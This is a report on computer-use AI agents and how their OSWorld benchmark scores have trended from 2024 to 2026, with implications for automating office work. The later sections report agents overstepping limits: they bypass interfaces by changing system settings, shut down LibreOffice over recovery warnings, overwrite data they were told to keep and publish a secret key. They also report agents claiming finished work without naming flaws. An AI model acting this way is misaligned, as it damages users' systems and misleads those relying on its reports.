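# Progress in Computer-Use Agents: Is the Trend Predictable, and What Does It Imply for Office Work?

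## Computer-use agents and three meanings of a predictable trend

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a computer by itself. It reads the screen, moves the mouse, types and often runs commands until the task a user described in ordinary language looks finished. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, by Sager, Meyer and colleagues, counts only programs that carry out the actions themselves, which excludes a chatbot that tells a person which button to press. Early researchers mostly trained such agents by trial and error. General-purpose language models then made the agents practical, because they come with background knowledge that nobody has to teach them for the task. *Computer Use Survey*, a review of the field, gives the example of booking a flight, where the agent has to know without being told that a $10,000 ticket is the wrong one. OpenAI, the developer of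 ChatGPT, released a computer-use agent to some paying subscribers in January 2025, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, now offers one that works on a customer's own desktop.

Some office jobs consist almost entirely of computer-based work, meaning paid work whose inputs and outputs all pass through a computer. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, written for a project that gives AI models computers and open-ended goals, argues that agents would "first partially, then fully, automate" much of that work if they could use computers as reliably as people and were still gaining in general intelligence. The agents of 2025 were not that reliable, and Tekofsky called them "still fairly unreliable and slow".

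Partial automation means that agents do some of a job's tasks while a person does or checks the rest, and full automation means that the job needs no person. How soon either might happen depends on how fast the agents improve. People often call that improvement predictable, but they use the word to make several different claims.

### The loop

Every agent of this kind runs the same cycle, which *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes formally. *OSWorld* is a widely used benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring. At step *t* the computer is in a state *s<sub>t</sub>*, which includes every file and running process. The agent receives only an observation *o<sub>t</sub>*, such as a screenshot, and picks an action *a<sub>t</sub>*, such as a click at a given pixel. The computer then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a new observation. The cycle ends when the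 agent declares the task done or impossible, or reaches a step limit, which was 15 in the 2024 experiments.

Sager and colleagues write the choice of action as *a<sub>t</sub>* ~ π(· | *o<sub>t</sub>*, *i*), where *i* is the user's instruction and π is the agent's policy, or rule for choosing actions. The "~" means the choice usually involves chance, so the same agent can finish a task on one run and fail it on the next. In practice, most agents also need a memory of earlier steps.

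The model controls the computer only through a separate program. Anthropic's developer guide *Computer use tool* explains that the model sends a request, such as "left click at 512, 742", and the program carries it out and returns the result.

Take a small office task: copy the total from a PDF invoice into the March row of an expenses spreadsheet.

1. The agent requests a screenshot, which shows a desktop with both files on it.
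2. It double-clicks the invoice. The digits are too small to read in the next screenshot, so it zooms in on the bottom corner and finds a subtotal of £1,070.50 and, below it, a total of £1,284.60.
3. It opens the spreadsheet, clicks the empty cell beside "March", types 1284.60 and presses Enter.
4. It presses Ctrl+S. A dialog box appears about the file format, and the agent clicks to dismiss it.
5. It takes one more screenshot, sees the figure in the right cell, and reports that it has finished.

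A person does this in about a minute. The agent could copy the subtotal, click one row too low, or miss the dialog box and leave the file unsaved. The last error comes from the gap between state and observation, since the screen shows the right number but the file on disk does not contain it. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests telling it to take a screenshot and evaluate the outcome after every step. OpenAI advises developers to check the saved result before reporting success.

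### Screen or code

An agent could also enter the same invoice in the spreadsheet without opening a window. A few lines of Python can extract the PDF's text, find the total and write it into the file. If the spreadsheet is online, the agent can use the program's API (a set of commands that one program offers to others) to write the value straight into the cell. An intermediate method uses the list of on-screen buttons, fields and values that operating systems keep, originally for screen readers used by blind people. The agent can address a control in this accessibility list by name, without locating it in the pixels.

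OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) presented screen, mouse and keyboard as a universal interface that works with any software made for people and needs no special connection. But working through the screen is slower and less accurate than using a direct connection. Anthropic's customer help page *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* gives the example of the chat program Slack, where fetching messages through a direct connection takes seconds, while clicking through Slack on the screen takes much longer and goes wrong more often. Claude therefore tries a direct connection first, then the browser, and the screen last.

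Other developers combine methods in similar ways. OpenAI recommends letting its GPT-6 Astra model write code to control the mouse, keyboard or browser, since one script can contain a whole series of actions. It also recommends using screenshots to check the result. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent with a single list of possible actions that includes clicks, typed commands, API calls and questions to the user.

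In *Hybrid Computer Use*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the screen adds when a model can also use code and the accessibility list. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 65.6% on OSWorld's computer-use tasks with all three, and 62.8% without the accessibility list. When it could no longer look at the screen or click on it, it scored 66.1%. The difference from 65.6% is within the variation between runs, though the model needed about 12% more steps without the screen.

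The research group Epoch AI found that about 15% of OSWorld tasks need only a terminal, the window for typed commands, and that an agent can do a further 30% by substituting commands and scripts for much of the intended clicking, so an OSWorld score partly measures coding ability. Programs that draw their own graphics may expose no accessibility data, which is a good reason to keep the screen as a fallback. According to Wang and colleagues, most reported OSWorld scores still come from agents restricted to screenshots, mouse and keyboard, so the agent on the leaderboard may work differently from the one in the product.

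### Harnesses and model generations

The harness, also called scaffolding, is the software around the model. It controls what the model sees, which actions it can request and in what format, how much of the history is kept, and how many steps the model can take. A model generation is a newly released model that replaces an earlier one from the same developer or a rival. The trend runs from one generation to the next, but every score depends on both the model and the harness.

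*Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models through 126 harnesses on the same 55 OSWorld tasks. One comparison changed only the format in which a model had to state its actions. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, dropped from 87.7% to 32.7%, while Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Flash Next rose from 28.9% to 81.6%. Either model can look far better than the other depending on the action format, which has nothing to do with skill at spreadsheets or email. Some failures had trivial causes. In one task, the harness required the position of a click as two plain whole numbers. Qwen put them in square brackets, and the attempt ended with a score of zero before anything happened on the screen.

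The design probably exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the harness repeated a rejected request without an error message. When Zhao and colleagues added one, the model they tested recovered from the vast majority of such errors. Models also differ greatly in how sensitive they are to the harness. With the best and worst tenths of harnesses excluded, GPT-6 Astra ranged from 84% to 94% and Claude Fable 5 from 52% to 88%.

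### What a score counts

Suppose the invoice task has four requirements: the right figure, in the right cell, in a saved file, with nothing else altered. An agent that meets three of them has either failed or earned 75%, depending on the measure. *RSIAgent* (2026) gives the two standard formulas. If task *i* out of *N* receives a score *s<sub>i</sub>* between 0 and 1, then

- partial score = 100 × (*s*<sub>1</sub> + … + *s<sub>N</sub>*) / *N*
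- binary completion = 100 × (number of tasks with *s<sub>i</sub>* = 1) / *N*

Partial scores and binary completion rates tend to be close on short tasks but diverge on long ones, because a single mistake can fail the whole task under binary scoring and a long task offers many chances to make one. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a successor to OSWorld with much longer tasks, checks an average of 27 points per task. The best agent it tested had a partial score of 54.8% and a binary completion rate of 20.6%. The partial score helps distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt, but binary completion is closer to what an employer would ask about, since somebody still has to find the error in an expense sheet with one wrong total.

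Neither formula works for an open-ended goal, such as "raise money for charity", that has no fixed list of steps and no single correct result. Observers can count the dollars raised or describe what happened, but they have no total number of requirements to divide by.

Tests also become saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that the test no longer tells them apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counts a test as saturated only if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are near the highest the test seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, the test has stagnated, and a better kind of model may still score clearly higher than the rest. Matching human performance is not enough for saturation, because models at the human level can still differ measurably from one another.

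Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with the index exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the scores of the first and fifth models divided by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its uncertainty. That uncertainty depends on an adjustable assumption about how many tasks the test effectively contains. For a test of 369 tasks, the size of the original OSWorld, with a top score of 85% and a fifth score of 80%, the index is 0.85 under the default setting, which treats the test as if it had only about 19 tasks. It is 0.04 if all 369 count in full. Whether a test counts as saturated is therefore partly a judgement, and Akhtar and colleagues report that most benchmarks change category when the setting changes, although their ranking stays similar. When a trend flattens near the top of a test, the test may be running out of hard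 tasks while the agents continue to improve.

### Three claims in one phrase

"Progress in computer-use agents follows a predictable trend" can mean any of the following:

1. Newer models are better than older ones.
2. They improve at a steady rate, which one can extend into the future.
3. A given score tells you how much paid work agents can automate.

Evidence for the first meaning is not evidence for the other two. The second and third don't support each other either. Scores could rise steadily on a test that has little to do with anyone's job, and progress might be uneven even on a test that matched real jobs perfectly. Predicting when office work will be automated requires both the second and the third.

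The first claim is the easiest to support, provided that the models are compared on the same tasks and in the same harness. Zhao and colleagues found that Kimi K3 averaged 58.3% across all 126 harnesses and the older Kimi K2.6 averaged 20.5%, a gap too large to attribute to a lucky setup. K3 scored only 3.8% in its worst harness, however, so a comparison that used different harnesses could still put the older model ahead. Tekofsky also reports that models from late 2025 substantially outperformed those from early 2025 on open-ended goals, but describes the project as "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment".

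The second claim requires more than each generation beating the last. If three successive generations score 40%, 60% and 70%, extending the average gain of 15 points predicts a perfect score two generations later. But the gain halved from 20 points to 10, and if it keeps halving, scores will never pass 80%. Three scores are too few to show which prediction is right, and percentages are awkward to extrapolate because they cannot exceed 100. Generations also arrive at uneven intervals, so a steady gain per generation need not be a steady gain per year. Tekofsky is careful to treat the trend's steadiness as an assumption, forecasting another leap "if 2026 looks anything like 2025".

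The third claim needs a different kind of evidence, about how test tasks relate to jobs. The *OSWorld 2.0* results give one reason for doubt. In mid-2026 Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a revised version of the original, short OSWorld tasks, and the same model scored 20.6% on the long ones. The first score would badly overstate the share of office work ready to hand over, and the second doesn't measure that share either. About nine tenths of the long tasks came from a small group of trained annotators, who drew on tutorials, online discussions and their own work experience. The tasks are realistic, but they are not a random sample of what people are paid to do.

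How much time an agent saves also depends on how long its work takes to check. If an agent copies 100 invoice totals and gets 80 right, but nothing marks the 20 errors, a clerk has to check all 100. Checking a copied figure takes nearly as long as copying it, so a score of 80% might save the clerk very little time. If a task takes three hours to do and five minutes to check, the same score could save most of the day.

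## Scores on short computer tasks, 2024 to 2026

Developers have reported scores on OSWorld since April 2024, so it is a natural place to look for a steady trend. The best score by a single model rose from 12% to 86% in a little over two years. How steady that rise looks depends on the scale, the models compared and changes to the test.

### The original test

OSWorld's 369 tasks run on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, and mostly use free programs such as the LibreOffice office suite and the GIMP image editor. The full instruction for one task is "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." Xie and colleagues drew the tasks from tutorials, forums and how-to videos, among other sources. About a quarter involve more than one program.

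Each task begins from a prepared desktop, often with the relevant file already open. When the agent stops, a script checks the result, for example by comparing a saved spreadsheet with a reference copy or confirming that Amazon's cookies are gone from the browser. The score doesn't depend on how the agent reached the result. Thirty tasks are impossible, for instance because they require a feature the program lacks, and an agent passes those by declaring them infeasible.

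The human score of 72.4% comes from computer science students with basic software skills who had not seen the tasks or the programs before. Their median time was 112 seconds, though a significant number of tasks took 15 minutes or more. Epoch AI suspects that the students spent much of the time on these longer tasks learning the programs. So 72.4% is what capable beginners scored on a test with some faulty questions, and someone who uses these programs at work would probably score higher.

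### Five scores and a change of test

GPT-4 had the highest score when the benchmark launched, 12.24%, using a text list of the screen's elements (the accessibility tree) instead of screenshots. No model scored above 5.8% from screenshots alone. In January 2025, OpenAI reported 38.1% for its Computer-Using Agent, compared with a previous best of 22.0%.

In July 2025, XLANG Lab launched a repaired version of the test, OSWorld-Verified, and asked developers to compare new results only with others on that version. The lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how a team of about ten people spent two months fixing some 300 reported problems. Some websites had started to block automated visitors or had changed their layout so that the scoring scripts no longer worked. Other scripts rejected correct answers. The original test also counted one task, customizing the background of a code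 editor, as impossible, although an agent could do it with an add-on.

Most of the later scores come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results. The 83.4% score for Claude Opus 4.8 comes from R&D World (2026), which tabulated scores from Anthropic's reports. The *OSWorld 2.0* paper gives 83.5%. The model's release date of 28 May comes from MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 4.8 With Gains in Coding and Honesty* (2026).

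| Date | Model | Score | Version and set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4 | 12.2% | Original; text list of controls, 15 steps |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 38.1% | Original; screenshots |
| *July 2025* | *Change to OSWorld-Verified* | | |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | Verified; screenshots, 100 steps |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | Verified; Anthropic's own figure |
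| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | Verified; screenshots, 100 steps |

The last date is for the official run; Fable 5 itself came out in June. The table leaves out agentic frameworks, which combine one or more models with extra software and often let the models write code. One framework, Intelligence-Indeed Agent, has the highest official score, 90.2%. The series may not gain many more data points, because developers are moving to the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0. For example, the software company Vellum lists OSWorld 2.0 as the measure of computer use for Claude Fable 5.1.

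*cua-speedrun* (2026), a paper on agent speed, notes that several developers have reported scores above the human score. It also cites an earlier study in which agents took longer than people on the same tasks.

### From percentages to log-odds

Extending the percentages in a straight line soon gives impossible forecasts. Between April 2024 and May 2026, the best score in the table rose by an average of 2.8 points a month. At that pace, it would pass 100% around the end of November 2026 and reach 118% by May 2027. Gains have to shrink as scores approach 100%, even if the agents keep improving as fast as before, because fewer failures remain to fix.

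Log-odds have no such ceiling. The log-odds of a score *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. A score of 50% gives 0, 90% gives 2.2 and 99% gives 4.6. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.4, while going from 89% to 99% adds 2.5, because the agent has to eliminate ten of its remaining eleven failures per hundred tasks.

| Interval | Months | Points per month | Log-odds, start to end | Log-odds per month |
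|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 to January 2025 | 9 | 2.9 | −1.97 to −0.49 | 0.16 |
| January 2025 to September 2025 | 8 | 3.1 | −0.49 to 0.53 | 0.13 |
| September 2025 to May 2026 | 8 | 2.6 | 0.53 to 1.61 | 0.14 |
| May 2026 to August 2026 | 3 | 0.9 | 1.61 to 1.82 | 0.07 |

Over the first three intervals, the log-odds rose by an average of 0.14 a month, so the ratio of successes to failures doubled about every five months. Extending that rate gives a score of 97% for May 2027. Forecasts made in log-odds cannot exceed 100%.

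But the percentages rose just as steadily over those 25 months, so the scores up to May 2026 give no reason to prefer one scale to the other. The August score slightly favors log-odds. Fable 5 scored 86.0%, while the straight line through the percentages predicted 92% and the log-odds trend predicted 88% or 89%. If the tasks count as a random sample, a score in this range has a standard error of about two points, so the straight line missed by about three standard errors, while chance could explain the log-odds forecast's miss.

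Each of the first three monthly rates also has an uncertainty of about 0.02 from sampling error. These rates are consistent with either a constant rate or a slowly falling one. For the last interval, the uncertainty is as large as the gain.

The choice of models affects the trend more than sampling error does. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic made available only to selected organizations in April 2026, had already scored 85.4%. If it replaces Opus 4.8, the log-odds rise by 0.18 a month up to April but by only 0.01 a month from then to August.

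The set-ups also differ. When XLANG Lab ran OpenAI's agent on the repaired test, it scored about 31%, compared with the 38.1% OpenAI had reported on the old one. Using the lower figure reverses the order of the first two rates, which become 0.13 and then 0.16. The step limit also rose, from 15 in 2024 to 100 for Sonnet 4.5. With 15 steps and screenshots alone, the best score rose from 5.8% in April 2024 to 42.9% for Sonnet 4.5. That is a rate of 0.15 a month, the same as between the two headline scores, because the fairer comparison lowers both the starting score and the final one.

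Anthropic's Sonnet models provide a cleaner series because they come from one developer and were all run on the repaired test with a limit of 100 steps. Yutori lists Sonnet 3.7 (February 2025) at 35.6%, Sonnet 4 (May 2025) at 41.4%, Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) at 62.9% and Sonnet 4.6, tested in March 2026, at 72.1%. Between successive models, the log-odds of success rose by 0.08, 0.22 and 0.07 per month. Sonnet 4.5 accounts for more than half of the total gain. A line of best scores can look smoother, partly because any developer or product line can set the next record.

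The best agents improved greatly on these tasks, and their average rate of improvement is easy to state. But there are too few scores to tell whether that rate is constant, and they don't explain why the log-odds should rise by the same amount each month. Extending the line by a few months is reasonable, but a forecast several years ahead would need other evidence.

### What OSWorld measures

Epoch AI reviewed the tasks one by one and found most of them simple. The median task takes six actions. One task of that length is to fill the background of an image with green when the image is already open in GIMP. About 12% of tasks take more than 20 actions and 5% more than 50. One of the long tasks, marking students' multiple-choice exams against an answer key and entering the results in a spreadsheet, takes 104 actions. Nearly half the tasks need little or no clicking.

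In some tasks, the hardest part is working out what the instruction means. One task is to align "the first textbox" on a slide, but the instruction does not specify whether to move the box or the text inside it. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether this task was too ambiguous to be fair. An agent that guesses wrong fails even if it operates the software perfectly.

About 10% of the tasks had serious errors, which Epoch AI considers normal for an AI benchmark. In one, a spreadsheet opens at 260% zoom and the user wants to zoom out a little, but the script accepts any reduction, even to an impractical 10%. In another, the user wants a rental car from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the script also requires a noon pick-up, which the user never mentioned. About a tenth of the tasks rely on live websites, so they can become harder or impossible overnight.

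Epoch AI objects to OSWorld as a measure of progress mainly because the test keeps changing. It says the July 2025 repair altered most of the instructions and scoring functions, and that about 10% of the instructions changed again afterwards. XLANG Lab, however, says it mainly changed the scoring scripts and reworded tasks only where it had to. Repairing a broken task can raise scores without any improvement in the models. But OpenAI's agent scored lower on the repaired test, although its harness and step limit may also have differed.

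Faulty tasks also distort the log-odds. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible to pass, the maximum score would be 90%, and log-odds measured against that ceiling would have risen by 0.17, 0.14 and then 0.21 a month, so progress would have sped up. The 90.2% framework score suggests that the ceiling is now at least slightly above 90%, but when scores are near the ceiling, accounting for even a few faulty tasks can turn an apparent slowdown into an acceleration.

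According to Epoch AI, a near-perfect score on OSWorld would mean that a model can carry out simple, realistic tasks on Linux with popular, mostly open-source programs. Most offices use Windows and Microsoft Office, but Epoch AI doubts that this makes much difference. It thinks OSWorld scores may even understate real ability if developers train mainly on the more popular software.

### Office tasks from screenshots alone

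A newer test, described in Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), has 52 tasks in the web versions of Microsoft Excel, Word and PowerPoint. For each task, the model received a short brief and the files to edit. It worked through screenshots, clicks and keystrokes, with no accessibility list or direct access to the files. Most tasks allowed 120 turns. A script then checked the saved files item by item and gave partial credit.

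GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had planned to publish a benchmark but could not find fair browser tasks that separated the leading models. It tried making tasks harder until a model failed, by removing shortcuts and adding more of whatever the agents had struggled with. Two tasks that involve following a drawn line account for most of the points the leaders lost, and for all the points Opus lost. Opus's 98% includes partial credit, but it completed the other 50 tasks in full, so it fully completed at least 96% of the tasks.

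Artificial Analysis then gave the models the same briefs and files, but with code tools instead of a browser. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher and cost much less. An attempt by Terra cost about 9 cents with code and 17 cents in the browser, while an attempt by Opus cost $0.94 with code and $2.90 in the browser. On a separate set of 25 long banking tasks, using code reduced Terra's costs by about 80%. An employer whose files can be accessed with code therefore has little reason to pay for a model to use a browser, even if the model makes no mistakes there.

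Five models, including Terra, Opus and the small Claude Haiku 5.5, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving, but they sometimes misread the screen. Across the seven models that Artificial Analysis audited, reading errors caused between 48% and 100% of each model's lost points.

The prompt told the models to finish once they believed the work was complete. In 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points (87%), the model reported the work as done without naming any limitation. Most of the 400 probably came from weaker models, since the leaders lost so little. Repeating a task helps only partly. For four models, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items that the model got wrong on every attempt, so two runs could agree on the same wrong figure.

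An employer therefore cannot rely on the agent's own report to decide which files to check. But the leading agents' errors are concentrated in a narrow kind of task, so an employer who knew this could check that work and skip most of the rest. Errors in real office work may not be so concentrated. These tasks came with a clear brief and the right files, while a large part of many office jobs is working out the brief and finding the files.

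### Where high scores did not carry over

OSWorld's tasks and scoring scripts are public, so developers can train on very similar material. Two tests from 2026 give an idea of how well skill on OSWorld transfers to other tasks.

For *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) used AI to generate 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop programs, together with scripts that check about seven requirements per task. The scripts agreed with human graders on 113 of 120 sampled attempts. The generated tasks were weighted towards multi-step work of above-average difficulty, so lower scores than on OSWorld were to be expected.

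*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA, 2026) tests agents on 305 tasks with an average of nine subgoals each, and an agent has to complete the earlier subgoals before it can attempt the later ones. The average task involves 3.5 programs, compared with 1.3 in OSWorld, and some tasks run on unusual versions of Linux. A language model judged the attempts, and it agreed with human annotators 94% of the time on whether the agent had completed a subgoal. An agent passes a task only if it completes every feasible subgoal.

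| Model | OSWorld-Verified | Newer test | Score on newer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | OpenComputer | 68.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | OpenComputer | 64.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | OpenComputer | 58.8% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 56.2% | OpenComputer | 32.3% |
| GUI-OWL-1.5-8B | 52.3% | OpenComputer | 5.7% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 46.1% | OpenComputer | 10.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | OSWorld-Pro | 75.7% |
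| MiniMax M3 | 75.2% | OSWorld-Pro | 28.9% |

The strongest models scored 7 or 8 points lower on OpenComputer than on OSWorld, and some of the others lost far more. In log-odds, GPT-5.4 fell by 0.3, which is about two months of progress at OSWorld's average rate, and GUI-OWL fell by 2.9, or about 20 months. GUI-OWL and EvoCUA are small models trained specifically for computer use, and Wei and colleagues conclude that their skill generalizes poorly beyond existing benchmarks. GUI-OWL scored ten points higher than the general-purpose Qwen-3.5-9B on OSWorld but two points lower on OpenComputer.

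MiniMax M3 had trouble with basic pointing. Only 39% of its clicks on OSWorld-Pro brought it closer to a feasible subgoal, against 92.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, and it sometimes missed the button that closes a window. It passed only 40% of the tasks in the category that tests less common programs, so unusual versions of Linux don't explain the drop. The harness may partly explain some low scores. Kimi K3 scored 39.3% on OSWorld-Pro, and it had lost 55 points in earlier tests when Zhao and colleagues changed the format of its actions.

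OpenComputer also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 343 tasks that suit either the screen or code. The model passed 73.0% through the screen, averaging 622 seconds per task, and 67.2% through typed commands, averaging 141 seconds. Code was over four times as fast but less accurate. In Artificial Analysis's later test, code was cheaper and slightly more accurate. The tasks and models differed, so the results do not show whether agents got better at code in the meantime or Office files suit it better.

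In these results, the leading models keep most of their score on unfamiliar tasks, so training for the test is unlikely to be the main reason the best OSWorld scores have risen. But for a weaker or more specialized model, a high OSWorld score is poor evidence of general skill.

OSWorld-Pro shows less evidence of steady gains from one generation to the next. Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 scored 76.7%, 77.7% and 75.7%, differences too small to measure with 305 tasks. The cost per task did improve, falling from $5.60 with Opus 4.8 to $3.36 with Opus 5. Some of the remaining failures may be the judge's mistakes, which would put the practical ceiling below 100% here too. Progress was fast among lower-scoring models. Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 10.2% in version 3.6 to 32.1% in version 3.8.

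## Scores on workflows that take people an hour or more

Few office jobs consist of two-minute tasks like those in the original OSWorld. In June 2026, XLANG Lab released a longer test, *OSWorld 2.0*, with 108 tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times the original median, and about 70% of the tasks take more than an hour. These times are approximate because two annotators each gave a range for every task, such as "2–5 hours", and XLANG Lab combined the midpoints.

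The tasks are long because their parts depend on one another. XLANG Lab rejected proposed tasks that only repeated a step or combined unrelated chores. It also built its own versions of 31 websites, including an email inbox, a bank and a visa portal, so that the sites cannot change between runs and a script can read their final state.

Unlike in the original test, the agent can receive messages mid-task that change what it should do, and it can put questions to a simulated user, a language model that has only the information the task's designers gave it. Only 10 of the 108 tasks change midway, and only 6 require the agent to ask something. Many more require combining facts from several sources (46) or finding information missing from the instruction (43).

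### An expense claim

In one task, the agent must claim back the cost of attending the AI conference NeurIPS 2025 and giving a talk at Stanford. The user says that the receipts should be in the inbox, that the agent can confirm the charges in the bank account, and that an earlier claim contains the user's personal details.

An agent took 493 steps on this task. It began by reading the reimbursement policy, which gives an account code for each kind of expense, such as 10120 for conference airfares. At step 10 it opened the inbox, which held messages from the conference, an airline and Airbnb. One Airbnb receipt lists $1,846.00 for four nights, a $260.61 service fee and $247.38 in taxes, and the agent has to pick out the total of $2,353.99. At step 139 it opened an old expense report, the only place where the employee number and cost center appear. At step 249 it checked the receipts against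 the bank's travel charges. At step 274 it wrote a short program to assemble the evidence into three attachments, and by step 290 it was filling in the form.

The task also includes a new email that changes what the claim should contain, and an inconsistency that the agent can resolve only by asking the user. Claude Opus 4.7 transferred much of the evidence to the form, but it got details of the daily allowances and attachments wrong.

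### First results and costs

The table shows the first results for four of the models, each with a limit of 500 steps. The first three could send several actions at once (batching), while MiniMax M3 sent one at a time. The last column is the average cost of an attempt divided by the share of tasks completed.

| Model | Binary completion | Partial score | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task |
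|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 | $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 | $196 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 | $52 |

The cost per completed task leaves out checking, which for Opus 4.8 means going through about five attempts for each finished task.

Completion rates fell steeply as tasks got longer. Of the 25 tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, GPT-5.5 completed six (24%) and Opus 4.7 completed five (20%). Both completed about 5% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes. None of the four models that XLANG Lab analyzed by length completed any of the 17 longer tasks. With so few tasks, a model that could finish 10% of such tasks would still score zero about one time in six.

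Task length doesn't fully explain the low scores. The leading models scored around 80% on the original OSWorld, but only 20% to 24% on the shortest of the new tasks. XLANG Lab classed 44% of the tasks that take people less than half an hour as hard for agents, and only 11% as easy. In one booking task, a pop-up keeps moving around the screen. A person can close it easily, but an agent working from screenshots clicks where the button was a few seconds earlier.

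### How the agents failed

According to *OSWorld 2.0*, the agents failed more often because they lost track of what the task required than because they could not click or write code, which was seldom the cause. In a purchase-order task, a manager posts budget rules and approved vendors in a team chat. Later messages make an exception for one item, raise the hardware budget and change the vendor. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet in order but missed a late approval. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a row it was supposed to leave alone.

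Other agents guessed when they should have asked. One task is a visa application that requires proof of $18,000, but the financial certificate on file shows only $12,000. Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall, asked the user for a new certificate and then submitted the application. Weaker models submitted it incomplete.

The agents also did little checking. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from or repairing errors. In 83% of GPT-5.5's attempts and 80% of Opus 4.7's, the agent stopped with important work unfinished or insufficiently checked. GPT-5.5 itself assigned these labels from reports on each attempt, and people then verified them.

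The low completion rates may somewhat understate what these two models can do. According to the same labels, a mismatch between the intended result and what the scoring system recorded may have contributed to the failure in about 40% of their attempts. With 27 checkpoints per task, a single faulty check can make a correct result count as a failure.

Some of the damage doesn't show up in either score. Agents that got stuck often forced their way past the obstacle. Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in 45 of the 108 tasks, mostly by changing system settings, and GPT-5.5 did so in 27. One agent repeatedly shut down LibreOffice and ignored its document recovery warnings. Another published a project without noticing that it contained a secret access key. An employer would have to check for such side effects as well as review the finished work.

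### Scores since June 2026

In August 2026, developers reported scores of 62.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 65.2% for Navigator n2 and 73% for Sai. All three are partial scores, so they should be compared with Opus 4.8's 54.8% rather than with 20.6%. Steel.dev, a company that tracks reported results, labels the figures for Sol and Sai as partial, and Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) does the same for Navigator n2, Yutori's own model. Sai's binary completion was 28%, and Sol's was 27% in a run by Snorkel AI, a data company that supported the benchmark. Yutori lists no binary figure for Navigator n2.

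The two measures can also rank agents differently. In Snorkel AI's run, Sai had a higher partial score than Claude Opus 5 but completed fewer tasks. Epoch AI charts only binary completion.

| Model or agent | Binary completion | Partial score | Source of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | XLANG Lab |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular, its developer |
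| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta, its developer |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic; modified tasks and grading |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Leaderboard entry with no explanation |

Opus 5 appears twice because the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard has two entries for it at the same effort setting. The higher binary score, 44.33%, is the best so far, but the lower one, 31.4%, is safer to use. A score of 44.33% doesn't match any whole number of completed tasks out of 108, though it does match 43 out of 97. The run may have skipped 11 tasks, in which case counting them as failures would lower the score to 39.8%, or the figure may be an average of several runs. The higher entry's partial score, 77.7%, is also well above Anthropic's own five-run average of 70.6%, which is much closer to the lower entry's.

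Muse Spark 1.3 has a similar discrepancy, scoring 32.0% in Meta's own run and 39.3% on the leaderboard. Two runs of the same model can therefore differ as much as two successive models.

The log-odds of completing a task rose by about 0.6 from Opus 4.8 to the lower Opus 5 score, a gain that would take roughly four months at the original OSWorld's average rate of progress. Yutori listed Opus 5 by 3 September, about three months after Opus 4.8 came out. Progress may therefore have been at least as fast on long tasks as on short ones, but the sampling error on the gain is about 0.3, and two models are too few to tell whether the rate is steady.

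The longer test shows gains that had nearly disappeared on the older one. Claude Fable 5 scored less than three points above Opus 4.8 on the original tasks, but its partial score was ten points higher in Anthropic's comparison on OSWorld 2.0, at 66.1% against 55.7%. Cheaper models have also improved quickly. MiniMax's binary completion rate rose from 4.6% with M3 to 26.9% with M3.1 Flash, and Alibaba's rose from 2.8% with Qwen 3.7-Plus to 19.4% with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

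Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had no scores on Steel.dev's tracker in late November or on the leaderboard in early December. Among the newest models with scores, GPT-6 Astra reached 72.6% and Gemini 4 Argon 69.2%. Both scores cover only the tasks that work without internet access, and Google reported Gemini's best of three runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives 70.2% for Opus 5 on the same tasks, so Astra's lead over it is small.

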